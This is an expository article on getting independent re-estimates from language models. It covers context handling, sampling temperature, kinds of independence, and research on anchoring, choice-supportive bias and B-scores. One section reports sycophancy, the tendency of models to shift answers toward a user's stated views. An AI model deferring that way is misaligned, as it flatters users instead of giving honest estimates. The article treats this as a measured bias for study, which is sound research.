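# Getting independent re-estimates from a language model that can see its earlier answer

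## How a model comes to see its earlier answer, and what independence means

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers a question by extending a text piece by piece. People often ask a model the same question more than once to check whether it answers consistently, to gauge how sure it is, or to average the answers in the hope that the result will be more accurate than a single answer. Each answer after the first is a re-estimate, and its usefulness depends on what text the model could see when it answered.

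Suppose a user asks a chatbot how likely a bridge is to open on schedule, and the reply is 70%. A few minutes later the user asks again in the same chat, and the reply is again 70%. The user can't tell from this chat whether the model would give a figure close to 70% in almost every new chat, or whether its answers would scatter between 40% and 85% and the second reply matched the first only because the model could see it.

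*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two possibilities. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then invited it to reconsider. When the first answer stayed visible and no new information came in, the model never changed it. When the letters "xx" replaced the first answer, the model switched on some of the same questions. Its perfect agreement with visible answers was therefore a poor measure of how firm those answers were. The researchers attribute that agreement to choice-supportive bias, which is being more confident in an answer, and more reluctant to change it, because it is one's own. Anchoring is the broader term for the pull of an estimate toward a value seen beforehand, whatever its source.

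### How the chat history reaches the model

A model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay the same throughout a chat, whatever the user types. The context changes with each turn. It consists of all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, including earlier turns and anything that software inserts. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the amount of text a model can look back on, to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from in training.

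Chat programs seem to remember a conversation because they send it to the model again with every message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history each time, with the model's last reply added as an "assistant" message and the user's new message after it. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". In the bridge example, the second request contains the question, the reply of 70%, and the question again, and the model continues that text.

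Both companies can also keep the conversation on their own servers. A developer using OpenAI's interface can send the identifier of the previous response instead of the old text. Anthropic added a similar option, message threads, in beta on November 2, 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). These options shorten what the developer sends, but the earlier turns still reach the model, and OpenAI still bills all of them as input. A developer who looks only at the short request could easily think the model isn't seeing the earlier turns.

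Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the developer's program may send that reasoning back along with the reply, so the history can contain more than the visible number. OpenAI offers a setting that feeds the available reasoning from all earlier turns into the next answer. If the developer deleted only the figure "70%" from such a history, the model would still see its reasoning for that figure.

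An earlier "assistant" message also doesn't have to be genuine, because Anthropic tells developers that they can write these messages themselves. This makes it possible to run the shown/hidden comparison, an experiment that asks the model again with its earlier answer visible in one condition and removed in the other. Removing information from the context is called blinding, and it differs from leaving the information there and asking the model to disregard it. Newer models restrict such editing somewhat. On Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic, a request fails if the program edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn, so an experimenter who alters the history has to leave out the reasoning that followed.

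In ordinary use, earlier turns often change a model's answer. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers given with the whole conversation present and answers to the last user message alone, and estimates that 44.7% differ materially (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The answers with the full conversation were also better on average, at 3.80 against 3.31 on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 4, probably because earlier turns usually contain things the user wants the model to take into account. Someone who wants an independent re-estimate wants to remove the earlier answer but keep the question and the evidence.

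A fresh context contains nothing derived from the model's earlier answer. A program gets one by sending a new request without the old reply. A person gets one by opening a new chat, as long as no memory feature (which stores material from past conversations and inserts it into later ones) brings the old answer back. A model working as an agent can get one through a self-call, in which it uses a tool to send a request to a copy of itself with a fresh context.

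Unlike a language model, a person who has said 70% cannot erase that answer from memory before guessing again, which complicates every study of one person's repeated guesses. Kumaran and colleagues built their experiment on this difference. They could record a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of the answer, "something impossible in human participants".

### Why repeated answers vary

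Two fresh contexts with identical text can still produce different answers, because the software that runs a model draws its words partly at random. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A token is a short piece of text, about three and a half English characters for Claude. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The usual formula is the softmax:

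$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/T)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing it, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

The effect of temperature is easiest to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are the natural logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 30% has −0.85 and 99% has 4.60. With only two possible tokens, the softmax makes the log-odds of the first over the second equal to $(x_1 - x_2)/T$, so halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. A token with a 70% chance at temperature 1 has about an 84% chance at temperature 0.5 and about a 60% chance at temperature 2.

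Log-odds are also useful for comparing estimates, because equal steps in percentage points are not equal changes of opinion. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% raises them by 2.50, since the odds rise from about 8:1 to 99:1. The reported effect of an earlier answer on a probability can therefore look quite different on the two scales.

The 70% that the user reads is a piece of text, which is different from the probability of drawing that text. A model might have a 50% chance of writing "70%", a 30% chance of writing "65%" and a 20% chance of writing something else. If the model reasons first, the software also draws each token of the reasoning, and a small early difference can lead to a different final figure.

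In principle, a temperature of zero removes the randomness, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token. But Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Developers also cannot set the temperature on many recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow them to turn it off. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error. With models like these, developers have to ask repeatedly to find out how much the answers vary.

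### Three senses of independence

Suppose the user opens a new chat, asks about the bridge again and gets 70% a third time. "Independent" has three meanings here, and opening a new chat does not make the estimate independent in all three senses.

The weakest requirement is that the first answer does not affect the second. If the first answer had been 20%, each possible second answer should still have been just as likely. This holds in a fresh context but very likely not in the original chat, where the first answer can influence the second without being repeated. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit. It chose 7 about 70% of the time over separate calls with new contexts, but only about 10% of the time over 30 turns of a single chat in which it could see its earlier choices. Both agreement and disagreement within a chat are therefore hard to interpret.

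*Independent draws* are a stronger condition. A model's replies to a given prompt vary around some average answer. The draws are independent if knowing how one reply deviates from that average doesn't help predict how another will. Fresh contexts make the draws independent as long as the calls are otherwise identical, with the same wording, model version and settings.

*Independent errors* are a different matter, because here the comparison is with the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, give a decomposition that makes the distinction exact. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and measured each error in powers of ten. For draw $k$ on question $j$, they write the error as

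$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the additional error that all its draws on that question have in common, and $u_{jk}$ is the deviation of the single draw. Independent draws require only that the $u$ terms be unrelated. Independent errors would require the common part to disappear as well.

In their data the $u$ terms were unrelated for answers produced side by side, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. Across questions, however, the full errors of two draws from the same model correlated at 0.906. This is because the answers to any one question scatter independently around a centre, but that centre is wrong by an amount that both draws share and that varies from question to question. If a model's fresh answers about the bridge centre on 70% while the best-informed engineers would say 45%, a hundred more draws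 will locate the 70% very precisely but won't reduce the 25-point gap.

The same data show why the calls have to be identical. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, and answers within a run shared any shift caused by its version. Before Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for this, one model's deviations correlated at up to 0.65, even though the model produced each answer without seeing the others.

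The study's models were fairly small, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the 0.906 figure may not hold for the strongest current systems. But copies of a model of any size have the same weights, so given the same prompt they have the same average answer and the same average error. Switching to a different model helps only partly, since errors in draws from two different models in the study still correlated at 0.591.

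Agreement between fresh answers is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Self-consistency, the practice of sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, relies on wrong answers being scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem coincide, using Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. On a set of four-option science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers coincided 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would coincide a third of the time. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, though some of the individual differences are uncertain.

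### Three jobs for a second answer

How much of this matters depends on why someone is asking again.

A consistency check tests whether answers to the same or logically related questions agree. For example, the chance that the bridge opens on schedule and the chance that it does not should add up to 100%. The check needs the no-path condition, because a model that can read its earlier 70% can produce the 30% by subtraction. Errors shared by the answers don't invalidate the check, because it tests only consistency, and a consistent model can still be wrong.

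A calibration probe tests how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and takes the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues read confidence directly from Gemma's token scores. They got the best calibration with a softmax temperature of 3.3, which lowers a raw 95% to about 71% and left an average gap of 0.09.

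A calibration probe also needs the no-path condition, so that the stated confidence depends on the question and the evidence, not on an earlier commitment. The errors that copies share are not a problem here, because they are part of what the probe is meant to detect. Even in a fresh context, a stated percentage may not accurately reflect the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) concludes that the confidence models report follows their commitment to an answer more closely than it follows that chance.

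Resampling means drawing several answers to one prompt, either to learn their spread or to combine them. Identical calls in fresh contexts give independent draws, which are enough to learn the spread. Averaging out errors also requires the errors to be independent, and fresh contexts don't make them so, however many are used. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model had an effective sample size of between one and two, meaning they carried only as much information as that many independent answers.

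## How an earlier answer pulls the next one toward it

Seeing a number shifts people's later estimates toward it, even when the number has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists test this in two ways. They may ask whether the true value is higher or lower than some figure before they ask for an estimate, or they may simply mention an unrelated number first. To measure the strength of the effect, they give one group a high anchor and another group a low one, and compute an index that Jacowitz and Kahneman used in 1995:

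$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate}_{\text{high}} - \text{median estimate}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

Suppose one group hears 500 as a possible number of fjords in Norway and another hears 2,500. If their median estimates are 1,000 and 2,000, the anchoring index is 0.5, because the estimates are half as far apart as the anchors. In people, the index is usually 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists disagree about the cause. On one account, people make a quick judgement based on the anchor and then correct it too little. On another, the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and these facts shape the estimate. Huang and colleagues think the second account is partly analogous to what happens in a language model.

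### Outside numbers as anchors

The early experiments on models used numbers from outside the model. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a forecasting game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on a coming Sunday. The prompt always included one background fact, for example the previous Sunday's 68°F. Some prompts added a low hint (someone's forecast of 60°F) and others a high one (76°F). In 151 of 162 comparisons, the models' answers were higher with the high hint than with the low one.

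Moving toward the hints is weak evidence of bias, because many of them were informative. A sensible forecaster might also move toward another person's forecast or a stock's lowest price from the previous week.

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure. The other 40 each followed a sentence containing an irrelevant number. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican followed a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 114. The researchers repeated most questions 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the difference between conditions was both statistically significant and large, meaning an index above 0.4 for the higher-or-lower questions and an average change above 20% for the others.

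The share of anchored questions ranged from 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to 22.0% for Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on. It was 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and 27.3% for GPT-4o. The less anchored models did better mainly on questions with irrelevant sentences, which shifted Qwen3-235B's answers on only 5% of questions and the smallest model's on 61.1%. The gap was narrower on the higher-or-lower questions, at 33.3% and 50.0% for the same two models. Both criteria count shifts away from the anchor as well as toward it, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model moves toward an anchor.

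Besides size and reasoning, a model's confidence in its current answer affects how well it resists an anchor. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, summarise an earlier result by Owusu and Feldman from the same year that models can resist an anchor when they are confident and wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resistance to an anchor is therefore no sign that the answer is right. If this carries over to repeated questions, an earlier number will pull the next one most when the model is unsure, which is also when an independent re-estimate would be most useful.

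### Where in the network an anchor acts

A language model passes its text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's information separately. Researchers can locate an effect by changing the model's internal state at one place and checking whether the answer changes.

Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring. In the higher-or-lower questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the final estimate through the layers before the middle of the network. The model had already answered "Higher" or "Lower" when it gave its estimate, so its own reply was also in the context, but that reply had hardly any influence. With so few questions and one model, the result only suggests that the higher-or-lower test mostly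 measures the pull of the outside number.

Owusu and colleagues found that the location differs between model families. They tested a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in both a base version and a version further trained to follow instructions. Each of the 100 questions offered nine numerical options and followed a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. The control prompts replaced that number with a string of X's of the same length, so any difference came from the number itself.

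Low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it in all four models. Low anchors shifted it by 14% of the range of the options in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 6% in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and high anchors shifted it by 20% and 2%. The influence ran through earlier layers in Llama, as Huang and colleagues had found, but through middle and late layers in Qwen.

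Within a model, low and high anchors acted largely through the same connections between components. Owusu and colleagues ranked these connections by their contribution to the effect and kept the top 5%. About two thirds of the connections selected for low anchors were also selected for high anchors, and a set chosen for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The connections differed more between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the low anchors' effect, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. An internal fix that works in one version of a model may therefore fail after the next round of training.

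### When the earlier answer is the model's own

In the bridge example, the model gave the earlier 70% itself, and that may influence its next answer in addition to the effect of the number. In a two-turn experiment, Kumaran and colleagues measured the combined effect and then tested how much of it depends on the answer being the model's own.

In the first turn, Gemma 3 12B answered a question such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option always differed from the true latitude by 50%, which made the questions hard enough that the model got about three quarters right. The researchers recorded its confidence in each option from the token scores. In the second turn, the model saw the question again along with a message about another language model, whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%, and gave a final answer. The researchers invented this adviser and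 wrote its advice to suit each condition.

They varied three things:

- **The earlier answer.** It was either visible or replaced by "xx".
- **The advice.** It supported the first answer, opposed it, or was absent, with "xx" in its place.
- **The adviser's stated accuracy.** There were six levels, in steps of ten percentage points.

This gives 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions. Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each condition, for a total of 72,000 second turns.

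Gemma switched to the other option in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. These are averages over all three kinds of advice. Most of the gap comes from trials with opposing advice, where Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. After supporting advice, it almost never switched in either case.

In the trials without advice, which come closest to a user asking again, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Kumaran and colleagues don't state in their text how often it changed a hidden answer, but the averages imply about 12% of the time. Those changes are the model's ordinary variability, which comes from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

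The hidden condition also differs slightly from a fresh context, because the second message told the model that its original answer had been replaced and that it could change that answer if it wanted. The model had no information about which option it had originally chosen.

#### The effect on confidence

A model could keep its answer and still become less sure of it, so Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence in the option it chose first before and after the second turn. Showing the model its earlier answer raised this confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In log-odds, that is a rise of about 0.9 if confidence starts at 50% and about 2.1 if it starts at 75%.

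To decide whether the final confidence was too high, the researchers compared it with that of an ideal observer, who starts from the model's initial confidence and uses Bayes' rule to update it based on the advice and the adviser's accuracy. Without advice, the ideal final confidence equals the initial one. Gemma's confidence exceeded this ideal by an average of 0.210 when its answer was visible but only 0.001 when its answer was hidden, so being asked again did not by itself make the model overconfident.

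Gemma's first answer gives the model no new information about the city's latitude, and so no reason to move its next estimate, because that answer was a random draw from probabilities the model can compute again from the same question. A colleague's answer would be evidence, because the colleague might know something else. The argument for giving the earlier answer no weight would be weaker if that answer had followed a long calculation or a search whose results are no longer in the context.

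The other models that followed the advice showed the same tendency:

| Model | Fewer switches when the answer was visible (percentage points) | Confidence added by visibility | Overconfidence without advice, answer visible | Overconfidence without advice, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.20 | 0.144 | −0.079 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.14 | 0.136 | −0.154 |
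| o1-preview | 24.5 | not available | not available | not available |

GPT-4o and o1-preview received harder questions, with the two latitudes closer together, to keep their accuracy near 78%. Seeing its first answer almost stopped GPT-4o from switching when it received no advice, but made little difference when the advice opposed that answer. Without advice, it switched in 0.7% of trials when the answer was visible and 35.2% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, it switched in 83.8% of trials when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden.

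OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the largest gap in the table, with switching rates of 42.6% and 18.1%. Reasoning was associated with weaker anchoring in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it did not prevent this effect. There is less evidence on o1-preview than on Gemma because the researchers could afford only 150 questions per condition and OpenAI's interface did not provide the token scores needed to measure confidence.

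The effect also appeared with other kinds of questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a regression to Gemma's answers on four-option trivia questions, which it got right 40.5% of the time. A visible first answer added 1.35 to the log-odds of the model's confidence, enough to raise it from 50% to 79%. The same regression, without refitting, closely predicted the model's confidence and switching on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

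#### Newer models

These figures come from a July 2025 preprint. Kumaran and colleagues have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the published abstract reports the same two biases: attachment to a visible answer and overreaction to contradiction. However, the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different design to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared the confidence the models expressed in a single turn with their confidence over five turns in which they could see their earlier answers. The study predicted that confidence would rise, but it fell slightly in Claude, by 0.032 on average, and barely changed in the other two. This doesn't refute the earlier finding. The models were already 98% to 100% confident on factual and technical questions, so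 their confidence could hardly rise, and the statistical tests used 15 observations per model. The study also did not blank out the earlier answers within the conversation. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that the 0.21 from Gemma applies to current models. Running the shown/hidden comparison on a current model would give a figure for that model.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

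A model that sticks to a visible answer might just be copying it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task so easy that it always answered correctly. In some trials they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of these trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own answer, averaged over the kinds of advice. If it had just been copying the visible answer, it would have kept both equally often.

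So the model did process the question again. But this control is more convincing for easy questions than for hard ones, because a plainly wrong option gives the model a strong reason to change its answer. A model may rely more on copying when it has little idea of the answer, as with the latitude of an obscure town, and the experiment with even numbers can't rule that out.

A second possible explanation is that models give more weight to what is written in the context than to what they learned in training. The model has to recall a city's latitude from training, while a visible first answer is already in the context. To remove this imbalance, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts needed to answer were in the context too. Gemma answered 76.0% of these questions correctly, about the same as before.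 It still switched less often when its answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%), and the size of this effect did not differ significantly from that in the main experiment.

In the third control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Seeing that answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch. It switched 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, a difference that was not statistically significant.

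This result separates attachment to one's own answer from anchoring. Under anchoring alone, a visible "b" should have the same effect whichever model chose it. If the effect disappears when only the stated source changes, it depends on the model treating the answer as its own, not just on seeing it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency, as in people, who tend to believe more strongly in an option once they have chosen it. In one experiment they cite, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned toward the judgement they had just made.

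The third control has a flaw, though. Its prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the main experiment included no such warning about Gemma's own accuracy. A model might give little weight to any answer of unknown reliability, including its own. A cleaner test would attach the same warning to both answers, or to neither.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) provides some support for the role of ownership. It studied models acting as agents that evaluate options, and found that choice-supportive bias increased when the agents perceived that they were in control. The bias also varied a great deal with how the prompt was constructed and how much of the context the agent retained, and larger models may show less of it.

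### Anchoring, attachment and deference to a user

A difference in tasks may explain why another model's answer had no pull, while outside numbers moved models' estimates in other experiments. In the latitude task, both numbers appear in the question in every condition, so hiding the first answer hides only the letter of an option. In an open estimate, such as the weight of a pelican, the anchor may be the only number in the context. A repeated question about the bridge is also an open estimate. The earlier 70% could affect the new estimate both as a number in the context and as the model's own answer, and relabelling it as someone else's would address only the second influence.

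A third influence is sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers toward the views a user expresses. The result can look the same as when a model sticks to its own earlier answer. A model that replies 70% after a user writes "I'd say 70%" may be deferring to the user, but when it repeats a 70% it gave earlier, there is no user's view to defer to.

This was the situation in the trials without advice, yet Gemma's confidence still rose, so Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results. They add that a sycophantic model should overweight both agreement and disagreement, whereas Gemma greatly overweighted opposing advice and only slightly overweighted supporting advice. This second argument is less direct because the advice supposedly came from another model, not the user.

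Training a model to keep its answers when users push back may make it less sycophantic without making it more willing to revise its own earlier answers, and could conceivably make it less willing. In an ordinary chat, several influences can also act at once. If a user writes "You said 70% earlier, and that sounds right to me", the next answer may reflect the number itself, the model's tendency to stick with its own answers, and the user's approval, and there is no way to tell from the chat alone how much each contributed.

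### Effects on a different question

An earlier answer can also change a model's answer to a new question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this effect in 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

Armstrong chose 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each kind. The questions for chess include "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Pairing any two questions about a subject, in either order, gives 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in total.

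The models did not choose their first answers. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn, asked the second question and measured the log-odds of a Yes to it. The effect of the first answer, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ is the log-odds after an inserted Yes and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ is the log-odds after an inserted No. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of calling chess mainly a hobby after a No to "Is chess a sport?" and a 60% chance after a Yes. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is −0.98.

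The two conversations differ only in one token, the inserted Yes or No, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. This is a more controlled comparison than replacing an answer with "xx", a string that would rarely appear in that position.

In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted answer changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the average change was 71 points. The effect varied widely around these averages. In about two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong analysed by confidence, the model would have given its second answer with a probability of at least 99% if asked the second question on its own. When an answer is that probable, a considerable change in log-odds barely changes its probability.

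#### The pull can run in either direction

A positive coupling means that a Yes makes another Yes more likely. In 15 of the 22 models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive. Some negative couplings are reasonable, since a person who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The sign of a coupling therefore doesn't show by itself whether the answers are consistent.

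Logic can't be the whole explanation, though, because the direction also changed with instructions that have no bearing on chess. In the main experiment, the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Under this prompt, 12% of the couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were positive. When Armstrong kept the questions and inserted answers the same but told the model to be a helpful assistant, 81% were positive.

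Blanking out the model's previous answer to the same question may therefore not be enough to get an independent re-estimate. If the chat also contains the model's view on whether the bridge contractor is reliable, that view may shift the new estimate up or down, perhaps unpredictably. A fresh context should also leave out the model's judgements on related questions, unless the user wants the model to consider them as evidence.

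### One direction inside the network

Armstrong also looked for the trace that the first answer leaves inside the model. At every layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read and add to. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The difference between the point for an inserted Yes and the point for an inserted No is what Armstrong calls the commitment direction of the question:

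$$d_q(l) = h_l(\text{Yes}; q) - h_l(\text{No}; q)$$

Here $h_l$ is the state at the answer token in layer $l$, and $q$ is the question. The conversation up to that token contains only one question, so the direction does not depend on what comes next.

If two questions have similar commitment directions, answering one should have a predictable effect on the answer to the other. Armstrong found that this similarity predicted the coupling on subjects held back for testing, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. The correlations were still between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for similar wording and for similarity in the model's internal state before it answered.

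The commitment directions also have a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them over many questions to get a single shared direction for each model and then removed it while the model was running. For a direction $u$ of length one, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - \big((h \cdot u) - m\big)\,u$$

The term $h \cdot u$ measures how far the state lies along the direction, and $m$ is the average of $h \cdot u$ over ordinary text. The operation sets every state to $m$ along this direction and leaves the other directions unchanged. Armstrong applied it to every token over a band of layers, and at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

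This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the shared direction, but the direction contains more than a record of earlier answers. Removing it also changed how some models answered questions with no earlier answer in the context. Even in a gentler version of the procedure, which left the first token of the text untouched, Qwen3-1.7B kept the same answer on only 60% of these questions and Qwen3-4B on 66%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of the model's general disposition to say yes or no, which is unsurprising because the method constructs it by comparing a Yes with a No.

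The gentler version otherwise did little harm. In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 1.3%. When Armstrong did not exempt the first token, the perplexity of Gemma-2-27B rose fifteenfold. Armstrong advises against using the technique in products without testing it on the intended task. The technique also requires access to a model's internal states, which users of Claude or GPT models don't have.

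The direction is present in every model, but its effect on the next answer varies. Armstrong pushed the internal state a fixed distance along the direction and recorded which way the second answer moved. In Mistral-7B, the push moved the answer the opposite way for none of the questions in the base version and for 49% after instruction tuning. The proportion also rose in the other two model pairs, from 0% to 14% and from 21% to 43%. Instruction tuning therefore seems to influence whether an earlier Yes makes another Yes more or less likely, though three pairs are a small sample.

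Armstrong tested only open-weight models, and the largest are probably far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The models answered with a single word, and Armstrong disabled thinking in the Qwen3 models that offer it, so the results don't show what happens when a model reasons at length between the two answers. Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, Armstrong didn't vary the stated source of the first answer, so a Yes from the user might leave much the same trace as a Yes in the model's own turn. The shared direction also comes from the contrast between two words. An earlier estimate of 70% has no single opposite, so it may affect the next estimate through a different mechanism.

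## When an earlier answer pushes the next one away

Seeing an earlier answer can also make a model less likely to repeat it. The replies then vary, so a user may mistake them for independent estimates. But a reply that differs because the model saw the earlier answer depends on that answer just as much as a copy would.

An earlier answer pushes the next one away if the two differ more often than answers from separate chats do, and pulls it closer if they differ less often. Suppose that in new chats a model says "on time" about the bridge 70% of the time and "late" 30% of the time. Two independent answers then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a higher rate within single chats indicates a push. A switch from "late" to "on time" may only be a return to the model's usual answer, since even an independent second answer would be "on time" 70% of the time.

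### Thirty separate calls and thirty turns

Vo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tendency to choose 7 as its random digit disappeared within a single chat. This was one result of a larger experiment with 36 questions, four on each of nine topics. For each topic, one question asks for an opinion, such as which digit the model prefers, and another asks for a random choice. The other two are an easy question and a hard question with correct answers. One of the hard questions asks for the 50th decimal digit of pi.

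The researchers put each question to eight models in 30 separate calls and again over 30 turns of one chat, and ran this procedure ten times. The wording stayed the same from turn to turn, and only the order of the options changed. For GPT-4o, the answer that was most common in separate calls lost much of its share in the chat:

| Kind of question | Share in separate calls | Share within one chat |
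|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard factual | 0.68 | 0.39 |

On easy questions the share hardly changed. Raising the temperature does not have the same effect as letting the model see its earlier answers. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o still chose 7 about 40% of the time in separate calls.

Vo and colleagues turn the difference into a measure, the B-score of an answer $a$:

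$$\text{B-score}(a) = P_{\text{single}}(a) - P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{single}}(a)$ is how often the model gives answer $a$ in separate calls, and $P_{\text{multi}}(a)$ is how often it gives $a$ within one chat. The digit 7 scores about 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The most common answer scored an average of 0.41 across the eight models on random-choice questions and 0.27 on opinion questions. On factual questions, where the researchers counted only wrong answers, the average was 0.15 for hard questions and 0.06 for easy ones.

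The paper proposes using the B-score as a filter that rejects answers whose score is too high. Adding this filter to other checks, such as the model's stated confidence, raised the accuracy of decisions to accept or reject answers by an average of 9.3 percentage points on the paper's own questions. For standard benchmarks, the paper reports a gain of 2.9 points in its introduction and 4.8 in its results.

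These gains probably overstate the score's usefulness. The researchers chose each threshold by searching for the value with the highest accuracy, which makes a method look better than it is unless the threshold also works on other questions. On random-choice questions, they also counted a rejection as correct whenever the answer's share in separate calls exceeded chance, and that share is one of the two quantities that make up the B-score. Much of the benchmark gain came from improving on stated confidence, which is a weak check. When they added the B-score to the answer's share in separate calls, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.8 points for Command R, Command R+, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, so someone who has already made 30 separate calls would learn little more from the chat.

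### Less bias or a request for variety?

Vo and colleagues think that models give less biased answers in a chat because they can see an imbalance in their earlier answers and correct it. As evidence, they show that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini can write a list of 100 digits that closely follows a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. This shows that the models can balance a list on request, but not that balanced answers are closer to the truth or to any view the model holds. Someone who asks for a random digit thirty times in one chat has in effect asked for a list of random digits, so answering 7 every time would be a poor response.

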